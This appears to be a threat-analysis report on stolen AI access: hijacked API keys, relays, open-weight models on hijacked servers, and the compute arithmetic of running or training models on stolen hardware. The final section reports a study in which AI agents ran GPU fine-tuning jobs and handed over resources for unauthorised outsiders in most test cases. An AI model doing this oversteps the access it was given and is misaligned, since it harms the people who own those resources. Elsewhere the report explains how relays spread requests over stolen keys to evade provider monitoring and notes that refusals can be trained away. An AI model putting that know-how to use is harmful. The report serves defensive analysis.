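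In spring 2026, a French-speaking political activist ran a hacking campaign for about a month using only stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14. The activist also used Claude to help build a search engine that combined the stolen records with older leaks, so that people could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

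Anthropic has good evidence about these cases because it could read what the attackers asked Claude to do. It is much harder to say how much they would have achieved without stolen keys. They could have opened accounts under false names or run a weaker open-weight model. The keys probably saved them money and trouble and made them harder to find, but the abilities they used were Claude's, and any paying customer could use them too.

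A third group made AI companies its main target. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation that had previously attacked hotel booking and financial companies, tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing the company's keys to several providers' models. It then continued its attacks using the stolen keys instead of its own. In about four days, it tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies. The group said it wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but it failed more than a dozen times to get it.

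Anthropic says that in all of these cases the attackers stole the keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems. Many of these customers had protected their keys badly, so the security of a hosted model depended partly on companies that had no part in building it.

### What a provider can still control

Stolen access gives a thief immediate use of strong models without buying chips or installing anything. The operator still holds the weights, so it can monitor requests, refuse them and revoke the key. A group that runs an open-weight model on a hijacked server avoids these controls, but it has to find suitable hardware and will usually have a weaker model.

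These controls work well against criminals who use their own accounts, but less well against those who use a real customer's account.

The provider can still read a request made with a stolen key, and a request to write malware looks the same whoever pays for it. But the provider loses the context that would make other requests suspicious. A new account that starts probing 42 organisations stands out, but the same activity could be harder to notice in the account of a software company, which may send thousands of technical requests every day. The French activist's software switched between stolen keys so that its requests would blend in with those of the keys' owners.

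A relay makes suspicious requests harder to detect. Suppose someone sends 300 of them in a week. If they used their own account, all 300 would appear there. If a relay spreads them evenly over 30 stolen keys, each key carries only ten. If each key's owner also makes 10,000 requests that week, the suspicious ones are about a thousandth of the traffic. The relay's other subscribers use the same keys, so even those ten are hard to recognise as one person's work.

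The provider can compare accounts, which no single victim can do. If the same few internet addresses suddenly send requests through the accounts of thirty unrelated companies, something is probably wrong. Unit 42 has published addresses connected to relays, which makes such comparisons easier until the resellers switch to new ones. However, some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no copies of their requests. If a thief uses such a customer's key, the provider keeps no copies of the thief's requests either, although automatic checks can still run while the model is answering.

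The model's refusals do not depend on who owns the key, so theft doesn't weaken them directly. But refusals did not stop the ShinyHunters affiliates or the activist from getting weeks of useful work from the models. Many steps in a break-in look like ordinary programming or legitimate security testing, and Storm-2139 sold tools for getting around refusals.

Providers can limit the harm from stolen access by keeping their most dangerous models away from ordinary customers. A stolen key normally gives the thief access only to the models its owner could use, which may not include the provider's strongest. Anthropic found that attackers in its hacking cases had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none had used the more capable Fable or Mythos models. It says the extra safeguards on those models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking work.

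This makes customers with special permissions valuable targets. A provider may let a trusted security company make requests that the model would refuse from anyone else, and a thief who takes over the company's account may get the same permission. According to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, OpenAI announced in April 2026 that members of its programme for trusted cybersecurity users must log in with passkeys or physical security keys. These are much harder to steal than passwords, but they don't protect API keys stored on servers, which can work without anyone logging in.

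Cancelling a stolen key ends the theft at once, and Jet Night's outages suggest that it hurts the resellers. But the relay can switch to another key in its pool, and a seller who guarantees access can send the customer a new account. Banning a criminal's own account hinders him more, because he has to get past the provider's checks again, while a criminal who loses a stolen key only has to find another careless customer.

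Cutting off a key also harms its owner. The same key may run a shop's customer service or a hospital's records software, so a provider has good reason to hesitate when it only suspects theft. It may also have a financial reason to hesitate, because it earns its normal price for the stolen work if the victim pays, and Unit 42 warns that victims have little chance of getting their money back. The provider is best placed to notice the theft but doesn't necessarily bear the loss. Misuse still damages its reputation, and a customer who receives an unexpected million-dollar bill may leave.

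A thief who needs only a few answers is the hardest to catch. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief who uses 2 billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while one who uses far fewer might go unnoticed. The 100 bait documents that Microsoft attributed to North Korea's Onyx Sleet would have taken about 300,000 output tokens by the earlier estimate. At $25 per million, they would have cost the victim $7.50. The provider also has little reason to refuse a request for a polite business document.

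## AI models run on victims' own servers

A thief who runs an open-weight model on a hijacked machine avoids the AI companies' controls and has to evade only the machine's owner. Evidence of this practice is newer and more limited than evidence of stolen keys, and most of it dates from 2026.

### UNC6508 and its borrowed clouds

The best-known case comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September and covering the second quarter of the year. Google saw open-weight models running in hacked cloud environments and suspects UNC6508, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Running the models there kept the hackers' prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial models.

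Very little else about the models is public. SiliconANGLE, Ticong and Morris, in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, don't name the models or chips, or say how many machines were used, for how long, or what the hackers asked the models to do. The models could have been small ones on a single ordinary server or very large ones on a rack of AI hardware.

It is not clear whose clouds these were. Ticong writes that the hackers had "already breached" the environments, which could mean they belonged to the research institutions the hackers were spying on. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, drawing on an NBC report, says the clouds were unrelated to the spying victims. If so, the hackers broke into them to use their computing power or to hide, which would make this a much clearer case of stolen computing.

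Google's John Hultquist told NBC that running models on other people's systems helps the hackers avoid detection and gets around the safeguards of commercial chatbots. This explains why they would choose an open-weight model over a hosted one, but not why they would run it on a hijacked cloud machine. A model on the hackers' own computer would be just as invisible to OpenAI or Google.

Running the model on a victim's server could give the group several other advantages. The server might have better chips than the group can easily get, since US export controls restrict sales of the best ones to China. If investigators find the model, the cloud account leads them to the victim. And if the server is in a network from which the group is stealing documents, the model can sort them there, so the hackers only need to copy the interesting ones. Nothing in the published accounts shows which of these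 reasons applied. The case is therefore decent evidence that the group wanted privacy, but weak evidence that it was short of computing power.

The group's other activity suggests that it could keep a model running for a long time. CyberScoop reports that it broke into a medical research university in September 2023 and went unnoticed until November 2025. Nobody has reported that the group used a GPU there, but one H100 running for those 26 months would provide about 19,000 GPU-hours, worth $57,000 at $3 an hour. Long access can therefore partly make up for having few machines, at least for work that isn't urgent. Research institutions are also good places to hide because, as Ticong points out, they already use a lot of computing and may overlook somebody else's AI work.

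Google's researchers don't know the full extent of UNC6508's campaign and might have found only some of the models. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the hacking allegations. Hultquist says that China increasingly relies on AI agents installed on hacked networks. He may have seen evidence that Google has not published, but the only public evidence is this one suspected case.

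### The intruder who asked for more GPUs

Mandiant's case from April 2026 is better documented. ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher, gives the fullest account. The intruder entered an organisation's Google Cloud account with an access token that a developer had exposed by mistake, and then built what amounted to a private AI system there:

- The intruder switched on Gemini Enterprise, Google's paid AI service for companies.
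- The intruder installed LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to many different models, and agent software called Manus, and made them reachable from outside.
- The intruder used retrieval-augmented generation to let a model search the victim's own data.
- The intruder asked for a larger allowance of Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs and ran several large machines with 48 virtual processors each.

The first two items needed little hardware in the victim's account, because Gemini runs on Google's machines and a gateway like LiteLLM only forwards text. That part of the case resembles the theft of API keys, except that the thief created the access instead of finding it. Only the machines in the last item could have run an open-weight model.

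Accounts differ on what the attacker obtained. SiliconANGLE says that the attacker started high-performance GPU machines. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) and *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026) mention only a request for a higher GPU quota, which would not by itself have given the attacker any GPUs.

The number 48 matches a machine that Google Cloud sells with 48 virtual processors and one RTX PRO 6000, a recent GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. Google Cloud also sells machines with 48 virtual processors and no GPU, so the match isn't proof, but together with the request for RTX 6000s it makes SiliconANGLE's version quite plausible.

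If the intruder had run five such GPU machines at $5 an hour each, the victim would have paid $600 a day. To reach the $100,000 a day that Mandiant has seen on some victims' bills, the intruder would have needed more than 800 machines, far more than a normal quota allows. Quotas therefore limit the theft of GPUs, but an intruder can use the same account to run up a large bill for a hosted model without starting any machines.

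Five of these cards would still be useful. Each could hold a model of about 150 billion parameters at half a byte per parameter, with some memory left for the conversations. Many good open-weight models are smaller than that. The intruder could have done all of this with the victim's Gemini access alone, so the request for GPUs suggests that the intruder wanted something Gemini would not provide, perhaps a model without refusals or just more capacity, though the published accounts don't establish which.

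### Agents that need no GPU

Some attackers use a victim's cloud to run AI agents without running a model there. In another of Mandiant's cases from the second quarter of 2026, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud and used it to steal thousands of passwords and keys from other organisations in under six hours. The criminal gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and written instructions, and the agents then ran the scans and fixed their own errors, according to Help Net Security.

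An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program. The program describes the situation to the model, carries out the instruction it gets back, such as "check the next address", and reports the result. This takes so little computing that a cheap server can do it for many agents at once. The model does nearly all the computing, and since the criminal used a chatbot, the model probably ran on the chatbot provider's machines. The victim's cloud mainly supplied innocent-looking internet addresses, as hijacked servers have done for spies for years.

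A newer case combines hosted and local models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server that Google's researchers found exposed on the internet. It held a system that analyzed security updates for popular web software to identify what each had fixed, then attacked sites that had not installed the update. Google, which had not seen a fully autonomous attack two months earlier, said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and use of flaws without human involvement.

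The system was connected to several frontier models and several local ones. The operator may have been comparing them, or giving the hard steps to the frontier models and the routine ones to the local models. Either way, an attacker who had local models still wanted hosted ones. It isn't known whose hardware ran the local models.

Attackers can also get such systems ready-made. Google has seen several groups, including suspected Chinese spies, use free agent programs that security testers wrote for legitimate work. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. These programs can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics according to the results. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity", so defenders can often spot them. Each program needs an AI model, which attackers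 can get through any of the routes to stolen AI access.

### Models that owners leave open

In the simplest kind of theft, the attacker installs nothing. Many people and companies run open-weight models on their own servers with programs such as Ollama, which Kimsuky tried. Ollama has no login of its own. It normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but owners often open it to other machines so colleagues can use it, and sometimes to the whole internet. A stranger who finds the server can then send it questions, and the owner pays for the electricity or the cloud bill.

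Many people are looking for such servers. Techzine reports that the decoys in Operation Bizarre Bazaar recorded an average of 972 attacks a day. A decoy run by Symantec received more than 127,000 requests.

These requests may have involved very little computing. If each of Symantec's 127,000 requests had been a real question and used 2,000 tokens on a model with eight billion parameters, the total would have been about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 at 30% of its rated speed could do that in less than four hours. Many of the requests were probably much smaller, because a scanner usually begins by checking whether a server responds.

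In June 2026 Sysdig reported that an attack tool was using a hijacked model to decide what to do next, which is more serious than free use of a chatbot. The case also shows that an attacker can split an agent across machines, with the attack program on one and the model on another. The model's owner then sees only text coming in and going out, and may never learn what the answers were for.

Open servers have two drawbacks for a thief. The owner has already chosen the model and the hardware, and someone who runs a model for a few colleagues often picks a small one that fits on a single GPU. Other strangers can also find the same server, and twenty people sharing one desktop GPU will all get slow answers. An open server is enough for a thief who wants a few thousand phishing emails, but a hijacked cloud account is more useful to one who wants a particular large model.

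### What one stolen server can run

The kind of machine largely determines what a thief can do with it. The table assumes half a byte (four bits) per parameter, a common way to compress a model with a modest loss of quality, and leaves a fifth of the memory free. The last column divides the memory speed by the 15 gigabytes a 30-billion-parameter model takes up, which gives an upper limit on speed for one conversation.

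| Hijacked hardware | Memory | Largest model that fits | Top speed with a 30-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary server without a GPU | 128 GB | 200 billion parameters | 7 tokens a second |
| One Nvidia V100, on sale since 2017 | 32 GB | 50 billion | 60 |
| One RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 150 billion | 105 |
| AI server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 1 trillion | 200 on each GPU |

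The last row matters most because it shows that a model with a trillion parameters, about as large as open-weight models generally got in 2025, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits in a single server. In practice the files are usually somewhat bigger because developers leave the most sensitive parts of the model uncompressed, but they still fit.

This estimate of how many tasks the server could handle at once assumes a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, is this size.

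1. The weights leave 140 gigabytes of memory. After 40 gigabytes of working space for the software, 100 gigabytes remain for the conversations.
2. The server keeps a record of each conversation, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every new token. In models designed to keep this record small, it takes about 70 kilobytes per token.
3. An agent with 50,000 tokens of history therefore needs 3.5 gigabytes, so 28 agents fit. A short chat of 5,000 tokens needs a tenth as much, so about 280 chats fit.
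4. For each new token, the GPUs read at most the 500 gigabytes of weights and the 100 gigabytes of records. Together they read 24,000 gigabytes a second, so this takes 25 thousandths of a second, and every conversation can advance by 40 tokens a second.
5. Real servers lose time on communication between the GPUs and other overhead, so 20 tokens a second is a more realistic guess.

| Use of the server | Tasks at once | Tokens written per second | Tokens written per day |
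| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with long histories | 28 | 560 | 48 million |
| Short chats | 280 | 5,600 | 480 million |

The arithmetic is no obstacle. Even the 280 chats would use less than 5% of the server's rated speed, because memory runs out first.

In March 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for its own service in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, which allow a rough check. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, and generated about 14,800 tokens a second running a model with 37 billion active parameters. Each user received a little over 20 tokens a second, so one server was handling around 700 conversations at once.

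That is more than twice the estimate for the stolen server. DeepSeek spread each copy of its model over many servers, so each GPU held only a small part of the weights and had much more memory left for conversations. Its engineers also wrote special software for this. A thief with one server and standard software should expect less, and the estimate of 280 chats may be too high for one who is also trying to avoid notice.

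Twenty-eight agents would still be useful to a small team of hackers. Over six hours, the length of the password campaign, the agents could write a total of 12 million tokens. Working in parallel, the server could write the 100 bait documents that Microsoft attributed to Onyx Sleet in about two and a half minutes.

A hijacked server offers a thief more privacy than a stolen key, but its capacity is fixed, and a stolen key can produce much more output in a short time. In one of Mandiant's cases, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator) used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to AI models in about 24 hours, Help Net Security reports. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the hijacked server could produce at most 480,000 answers a day. The 28 agents would need about nine months to write the 13 billion output tokens that a million dollars bought in the earlier example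 of a stolen key.

### How little some campaigns need

Many harmful uses of AI can run on models with fewer than a trillion parameters. *Small models, big threats*, a paper on the misuse of AI that runs on modest hardware, estimated the computing needed for a range of harmful campaigns. Ten V100 GPUs would provide more than enough for all of them.

Ten V100s are a small amount of hardware. Nvidia introduced the chip in 2017, and ten of them can do roughly as much arithmetic as one and a quarter H100s. At 30% of their rated speed, they could run a model of 30 billion parameters at about 6,000 tokens a second, or over 500 million tokens a day. That is enough for a million emails of 500 tokens each. A criminal gang would probably run out of email addresses, or people to handle the replies, before it ran out of computing power.

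The estimate assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job. This is plausible for writing fraudulent emails or posting propaganda under many names, since the text only has to be fluent and roughly suited to the reader. It is less plausible for an agent that has to navigate an unfamiliar company network, where one wrong step can ruin hours of work. The system that Google found in November used frontier models as well as local ones, which suggests that its operator did not think small models were enough.

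The assumption becomes more likely to hold over time. Developers keep making small models more capable, so a task that needs a large model this year may need only ten old chips two years from now. Such a campaign already needs so little computing that controls on computing can't do much to stop it. A university department might have ten V100s, and a thief who can't hijack them could buy used ones.

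How much capability a thief gives up by using open-weight models depends on how far those models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A year earlier, it had found gaps of five to 22 months, depending on the test. If the gap in late 2026 is between three months and a year, a thief with a hijacked AI server can run a model roughly as capable as the best closed model from some point between late 2025 and mid-2026.

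In the abilities that matter most to attackers, open-weight models can trail the strongest models by more than the average gap. Their developers pay close attention to well-known tests, and a model can do well on those while being much worse at long, unusual tasks. However, anyone who holds the weights can train away a model's refusals with fairly little extra computing, so an open-weight model with somewhat lower test scores may be more useful for a crime than a stronger model that refuses.

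### If someone steals a closed model's weights

A thief could also get a leading model by copying its weights. Criminals already steal models from companies that are easier to break into. Mandiant investigated a case in which extortionists took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both. Mitchell describes another in which thieves took source code, prompts and model-running scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Both groups wanted a ransom, and neither victim was a leading AI developer.

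UNC6508 is more worrying because, according to Google, it has also targeted proprietary AI research. A group that can steal a model could then run it on servers it has already compromised, though Google has not reported UNC6508 doing this.

The weights save a thief almost all of the developer's computing. Dividing the first section's rule of thumb for training by the one for inference gives:

Training FLOP ÷ inference FLOP per token = 3 × training tokens

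Whatever the model's size, the thief would have to process three times as many tokens as the developer trained it on before using as much computing as the training did. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that is 60 trillion, which would take the stolen server about 340 years at 5,600 tokens a second. This comparison leaves out the developer's experiments and failed attempts, which the thief doesn't have to pay for either.

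The thief's main problem is memory. The developers of the largest closed models don't publish their sizes, but suppose that one has five trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would need five servers with eight H100s each, leaving a fifth of the memory free. Uncompressed, at two bytes per parameter, it would need 20 servers. The servers could pass results from one to the next over an ordinary data-centre network, because the results for one token are only tens of kilobytes.

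Five servers have 40 GPUs, which would cost $2,880 a day to rent at $3 per GPU-hour. A state could easily afford that, and so could many criminal groups. Hijacking five servers would be harder than hijacking one because they should all be in the same building, but a mid-sized AI company or a university might have them. The thief would also need software that fits the model's design, which is perhaps one reason to steal the source code along with the weights.

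Running one copy of a stolen model for a team of hackers therefore takes little computing power. Serving the model to as many users as its developer does takes far more. In early 2025, DeepSeek's service used an average of about 227 servers, or 1,800 GPUs, to generate 168 billion tokens in a day. Far fewer people used AI agents then, and the largest American companies have many more users than DeepSeek.

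The same is true of agents. To run 10,000 of them around the clock, a government would need about 360 servers at 28 agents each, even with the trillion-parameter model. Those servers would contain nearly 2,900 H100s and draw about 3.6 megawatts. A million agents would take a hundred times as much hardware and power, which only a few companies and states could supply.

| Use of a trillion-parameter model | Servers | H100s |
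| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 agents | 1 | 8 |
| 10,000 agents | 360 | 2,900 |
| 1 million agents | 36,000 | 290,000 |

Each hijacked server can run its own copy of the model, as with GPUs rented through many small accounts, so 360 servers in 360 different companies would do almost as well as 360 in one building. But the hijacker would have to find 360 owners of servers with eight H100s, break into each server, and copy the weights onto it. If each owner noticed after ten days, the hijacker would have to replace 36 servers a day.

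Each copy would also give someone else a chance to take the weights. An administrator who found 500 gigabytes of unfamiliar files on a server might delete them, but a rival gang like those that fought over Ray clusters would probably keep them. A state that had worked hard to steal a closed model would have good reason to run it only on machines it controlled, even if it had fewer of them. Hijacked servers suit open-weight models much better, because a thief who loses a server can download the weights again.

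## Whether a large model could be trained on stolen computing

None of the break-ins described so far involved training a large model on hijacked machines. The ShadowRay attackers had the best opportunity, because they controlled clusters that companies had set up for training, but they used them to mine cryptocurrency. The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that it has never happened, because a stolen job on a training cluster looks much like the owner's own work, and an owner who found one might delete it and say nothing.

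### A thousand stolen GPUs

Training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved)

Suppose a thief controls 1,000 A100 GPUs. Nvidia rates each one at 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and a competent team might get 40% of that in a training run, so the thief would have about 1.25 × 10^17 FLOP a second. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which these GPUs could do in 28 days. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which they could do in five years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take them 127 years.

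| Hijacked A100s | GPT-3's scale | GPT-4's scale | Grok 4's scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 6 months | 34 years | 850 years |
| 1,000 | 28 days | 5 years | 127 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 6 months | 13 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 19 days | 15 months |

The number of A100s in the first row is roughly the most that the largest hijacked Ray cluster could have contained, judging by its rental value. Using H100s instead would cut all the times to about a third.

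Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an openly documented run between GPT-3 and GPT-4 in scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the compute through their foundation. The model has 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, so training it takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The run is due to finish on 1 December, 90 days after the announcement, which implies the equivalent of roughly 2,600 A100s, or 800 H100s, at 40% of their rated speed. The thief's 1,000 A100s would take nearly eight months to do the same job.

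Someone with 1,000 stolen GPUs could train a model comparable to GPT-3 in a month, but it would hardly be worth the trouble, because anyone can download far better models for free. Training a model that might be better than the free ones would take years with the same GPUs.

### Slow links, lost machines and large bills

Even 28 days is too optimistic for most hijacked machines, because the formula leaves out the exchanges of data between chips, which normally happen several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. The internet carries data 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than the links inside a data centre, according to *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay by Pluralis, a company that sells ways around this problem.

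GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Training it takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 2,800 gigabytes in total, so one copy needs at least 35 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. A run of this size takes about 94,000 steps, or one every 26 seconds on the thief's GPUs. If the copies were in different places, each would have to send and receive a full set of parameter changes after every step. Over a one-gigabit connection, with 32 bits for each parameter, that would take about three hours per step, so the exchanges alone would take 33 years over the whole run.

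Owners would also keep taking their machines back. The 1,000 GPUs would fill 125 servers, and if owners noticed after ten days on average, the thief would lose a server about every two hours. An ordinary training run has to stop each time and restart from the last saved copy. If each interruption took half an hour, the run would lose a quarter of its time. The thief would also have to hijack 350 replacement servers over the 28 days, and a five-year run would need about 23,000.

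Months of full load are also expensive. At $3.50 an hour for each A100, 1,000 GPUs would cost their owners $84,000 a day, or $2.4 million over 28 days. Spread over 125 owners, this is less than $700 a day each, which a large company might overlook for a while, but spreading the machines out makes the links between them slow. If all 1,000 GPUs were in one building, the links would be fast, but the GPUs would have a single owner who would presumably be using them.

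### How training can spread over many sites

Engineers have already found ways around much of the communication problem. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method for training one model at several sites that exchange results only occasionally. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews DiLoCo and its successors. The basic method works like this:

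1. Each site starts with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, from a few dozen up to 500.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference is its correction.
4. The sites average their corrections and use the average to update the shared weights, taking account of the direction of earlier updates.
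5. Every site loads the updated weights and starts again.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data. They can reduce the amount further by rounding each number in the correction to four bits instead of 32, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. They can also send one part of the model while they keep training.

These savings make the model somewhat worse. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the same pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one site to produce an equally good model.

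Suppose the thief's 1,000 A100s are in 25 clusters of 40, so that each cluster can hold a full copy of the GPT-3-sized model. If the clusters exchange four-bit corrections after every 100 steps, each exchange takes 23 minutes and the training between exchanges takes 43 minutes, and the clusters can do both at the same time. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, 25 sites need about 1.9 times as much compute as one, so the run would take 52 days rather than 33 years. A run at GPT-4's scale would take more than nine years, and reducing communication could not shorten it, because the limit is the number of chips.

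### The largest public runs

Groups of willing participants have trained models at GPT-3's scale over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such run with a published token count and compares it with two earlier ones. The FLOP figures here come from the rule of thumb for training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

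| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Machines | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s | 33% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | 24% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 participants, about 17 contributing at a time | 67% |

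Training Consilience took almost as much compute as training GPT-3, but the model did no better than guessing, so compute alone is a poor guide to how well a model will perform. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023.

Anyone with at least eight B200s, an Nvidia GPU newer than the H100, could join the Covenant run. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed corrections over ordinary internet connections. The settings Lidin and colleagues give imply that the run lasted about 80 days at 7 × 10^16 FLOP a second, roughly half the speed of the thief's 1,000 A100s.

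*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports that its method can train a model with 107 billion parameters over a one-gigabit network. The company 0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that this run, not Covenant-72B, holds the record. The parameter count alone doesn't show which run used more compute, because a model of that size trained on ten billion tokens would need only about a seventy-fifth of Covenant-72B's compute. 0G Labs has begun training the model again in public and promises to release it. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a Fair Observer opinion piece in favour of such projects, says that the company Pluralis trained an eight-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of different GPUs, including ones in gaming computers.

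Epoch AI expects the shortage of chips, rather than slow connections, to limit these projects. The largest runs it counted in December 2025 used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak, which is the scale of GPT-4's training. The money invested in Bitcoin mining, about $30 billion, would buy enough AI hardware for 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

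Epoch AI may have understated the gap between these projects and a leading data centre. It estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, a three-hundredth of the speed of a leading data centre. At that speed, the whole training run would have taken six days, but the published settings imply a speed about 13 times lower.

Epoch AI's comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin are both discouraging for a thief. To match Folding@home, a thief would need to hijack about 19,000 A100s running at 40% of their rated speed. Bitcoin's miners bought their machines because they expected to be paid, but a thief's victims get nothing, so they have no such reason to buy more.

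### From volunteers to victims

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own data centres from communities that train a model over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches an example of the corporate kind, a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. A thief would have the slow connections of a community project without the cooperation of its participants.

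The savings in communication should still carry over to stolen computers, because the mathematics is the same whether or not the owners have given permission. Hijacked cloud servers may even have faster connections than Covenant-72B's participants, who Lidin and colleagues assumed could upload at 110 megabits a second.

Tolerance for lost machines carries over only in part to training on stolen computers. The best evidence comes from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026). In the system it describes, groups of chips train separately and send parts of the model to a central synchroniser, which can proceed with results from a single group but waits briefly for others if there is time. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With eight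 groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional method that can also continue with fewer chips. The two methods produced about equally good models.

The thief's 125 servers would fail much less often in total. But the simulated chips failed independently and came back after a delay, whereas an owner who finds an intruder won't give the server back. Hijacked machines can also disappear together, for example when a security company publishes the flaw that let the thief in. Covenant-72B paid people to join and usually had several to spare, so it replaced participants who left, but a thief has to break into another machine for each replacement.

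Douillard and colleagues also tested "scavenging", in which a training run borrows machines whenever they are free. Four permanent groups of chips, helped by up to 12 temporary ones, trained a small model in 62% of the normal time. This would suit a state with some chips of its own, which could keep the shared weights and the synchroniser on its own machines and use stolen ones only for extra speed. But with a similar gain, a five-year run would still take about three years. The largest model in any of these tests also had only nine billion parameters.

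Mixed hardware is a bigger problem for a thief. Google's test combined two generations of its own AI chips, with the slowest groups 18% behind the fastest, while a collection of hijacked machines might include GPUs that differ tenfold in speed. DiLoCo also requires each site to have enough memory for a full copy of the model, which is probably why Covenant-72B required eight B200s. Pluralis avoids this requirement by splitting the model across machines, so gaming cards can help, but it has shown that this method works only for models of about eight billion parameters.

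The run would also be difficult to keep secret. With DiLoCo, every hijacked site holds a complete copy of the unfinished model and the address of the synchroniser that receives its corrections. An investigator who finds one site can copy the weights, look for the synchroniser, or send it false corrections. The Covenant-72B training run used tests to check that each contribution improved the model before accepting it, and a thief would need similar checks.

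Reinforcement learning is probably the kind of training best suited to scattered machines. It usually comes after the main training run. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. The machines that make the attempts don't have to communicate with each other, and they can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Epoch AI reports that the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, and that the machines making attempts did four times as much computing as those adjusting the weights. If a thief lost access to one of the machines making attempts, only a few attempts would be lost.

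### Fine-tuning on somebody else's GPUs

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chat model by training it on 14.8 billion more tokens, about 1.3% as many as in its original training. One server with eight H100s could do this in 23 days at 40% of its rated speed. Many fine-tuning jobs need far less data, and the server would finish one with 100 million tokens in under four hours.

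Common methods of training an existing model keep its original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. Memory is a greater obstacle to updating every weight, which for a 72-billion-parameter model would take about 1,150 gigabytes, nearly twice what the server has.

A thief who fine-tunes an open-weight model avoids nearly all the problems of training a large model from scratch on stolen computing. The job fits on one machine, needs no outside connections, and may finish before the owner notices. The weights it adds are also small enough to copy quickly.

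*Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers put an AI agent with access to GPUs in a group on Lark, a workplace chat service. Someone with no right to use the GPUs asked the agent to fine-tune a model, and it did. The requester never got a password or direct access to the machine. The researchers had set up the agent themselves, so this was not a real theft, but it would have been if the GPUs had belonged to an unsuspecting company.

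Zeng and colleagues also wrote 900 requests for agents in simulated workplaces. When an outsider asked for a resource itself, such as a key or control of a server, the agents gave it up in 3% to 8% of cases, depending on the model. When the outsider instead asked the agent to use the resource on their behalf, 70% to 90% of requests succeeded. For requests to use GPUs, servers and similar hardware, the success rate was 55% to 82%. Running a training job on a GPU is normal work for an agent, so the only warning sign may be who asked for it.

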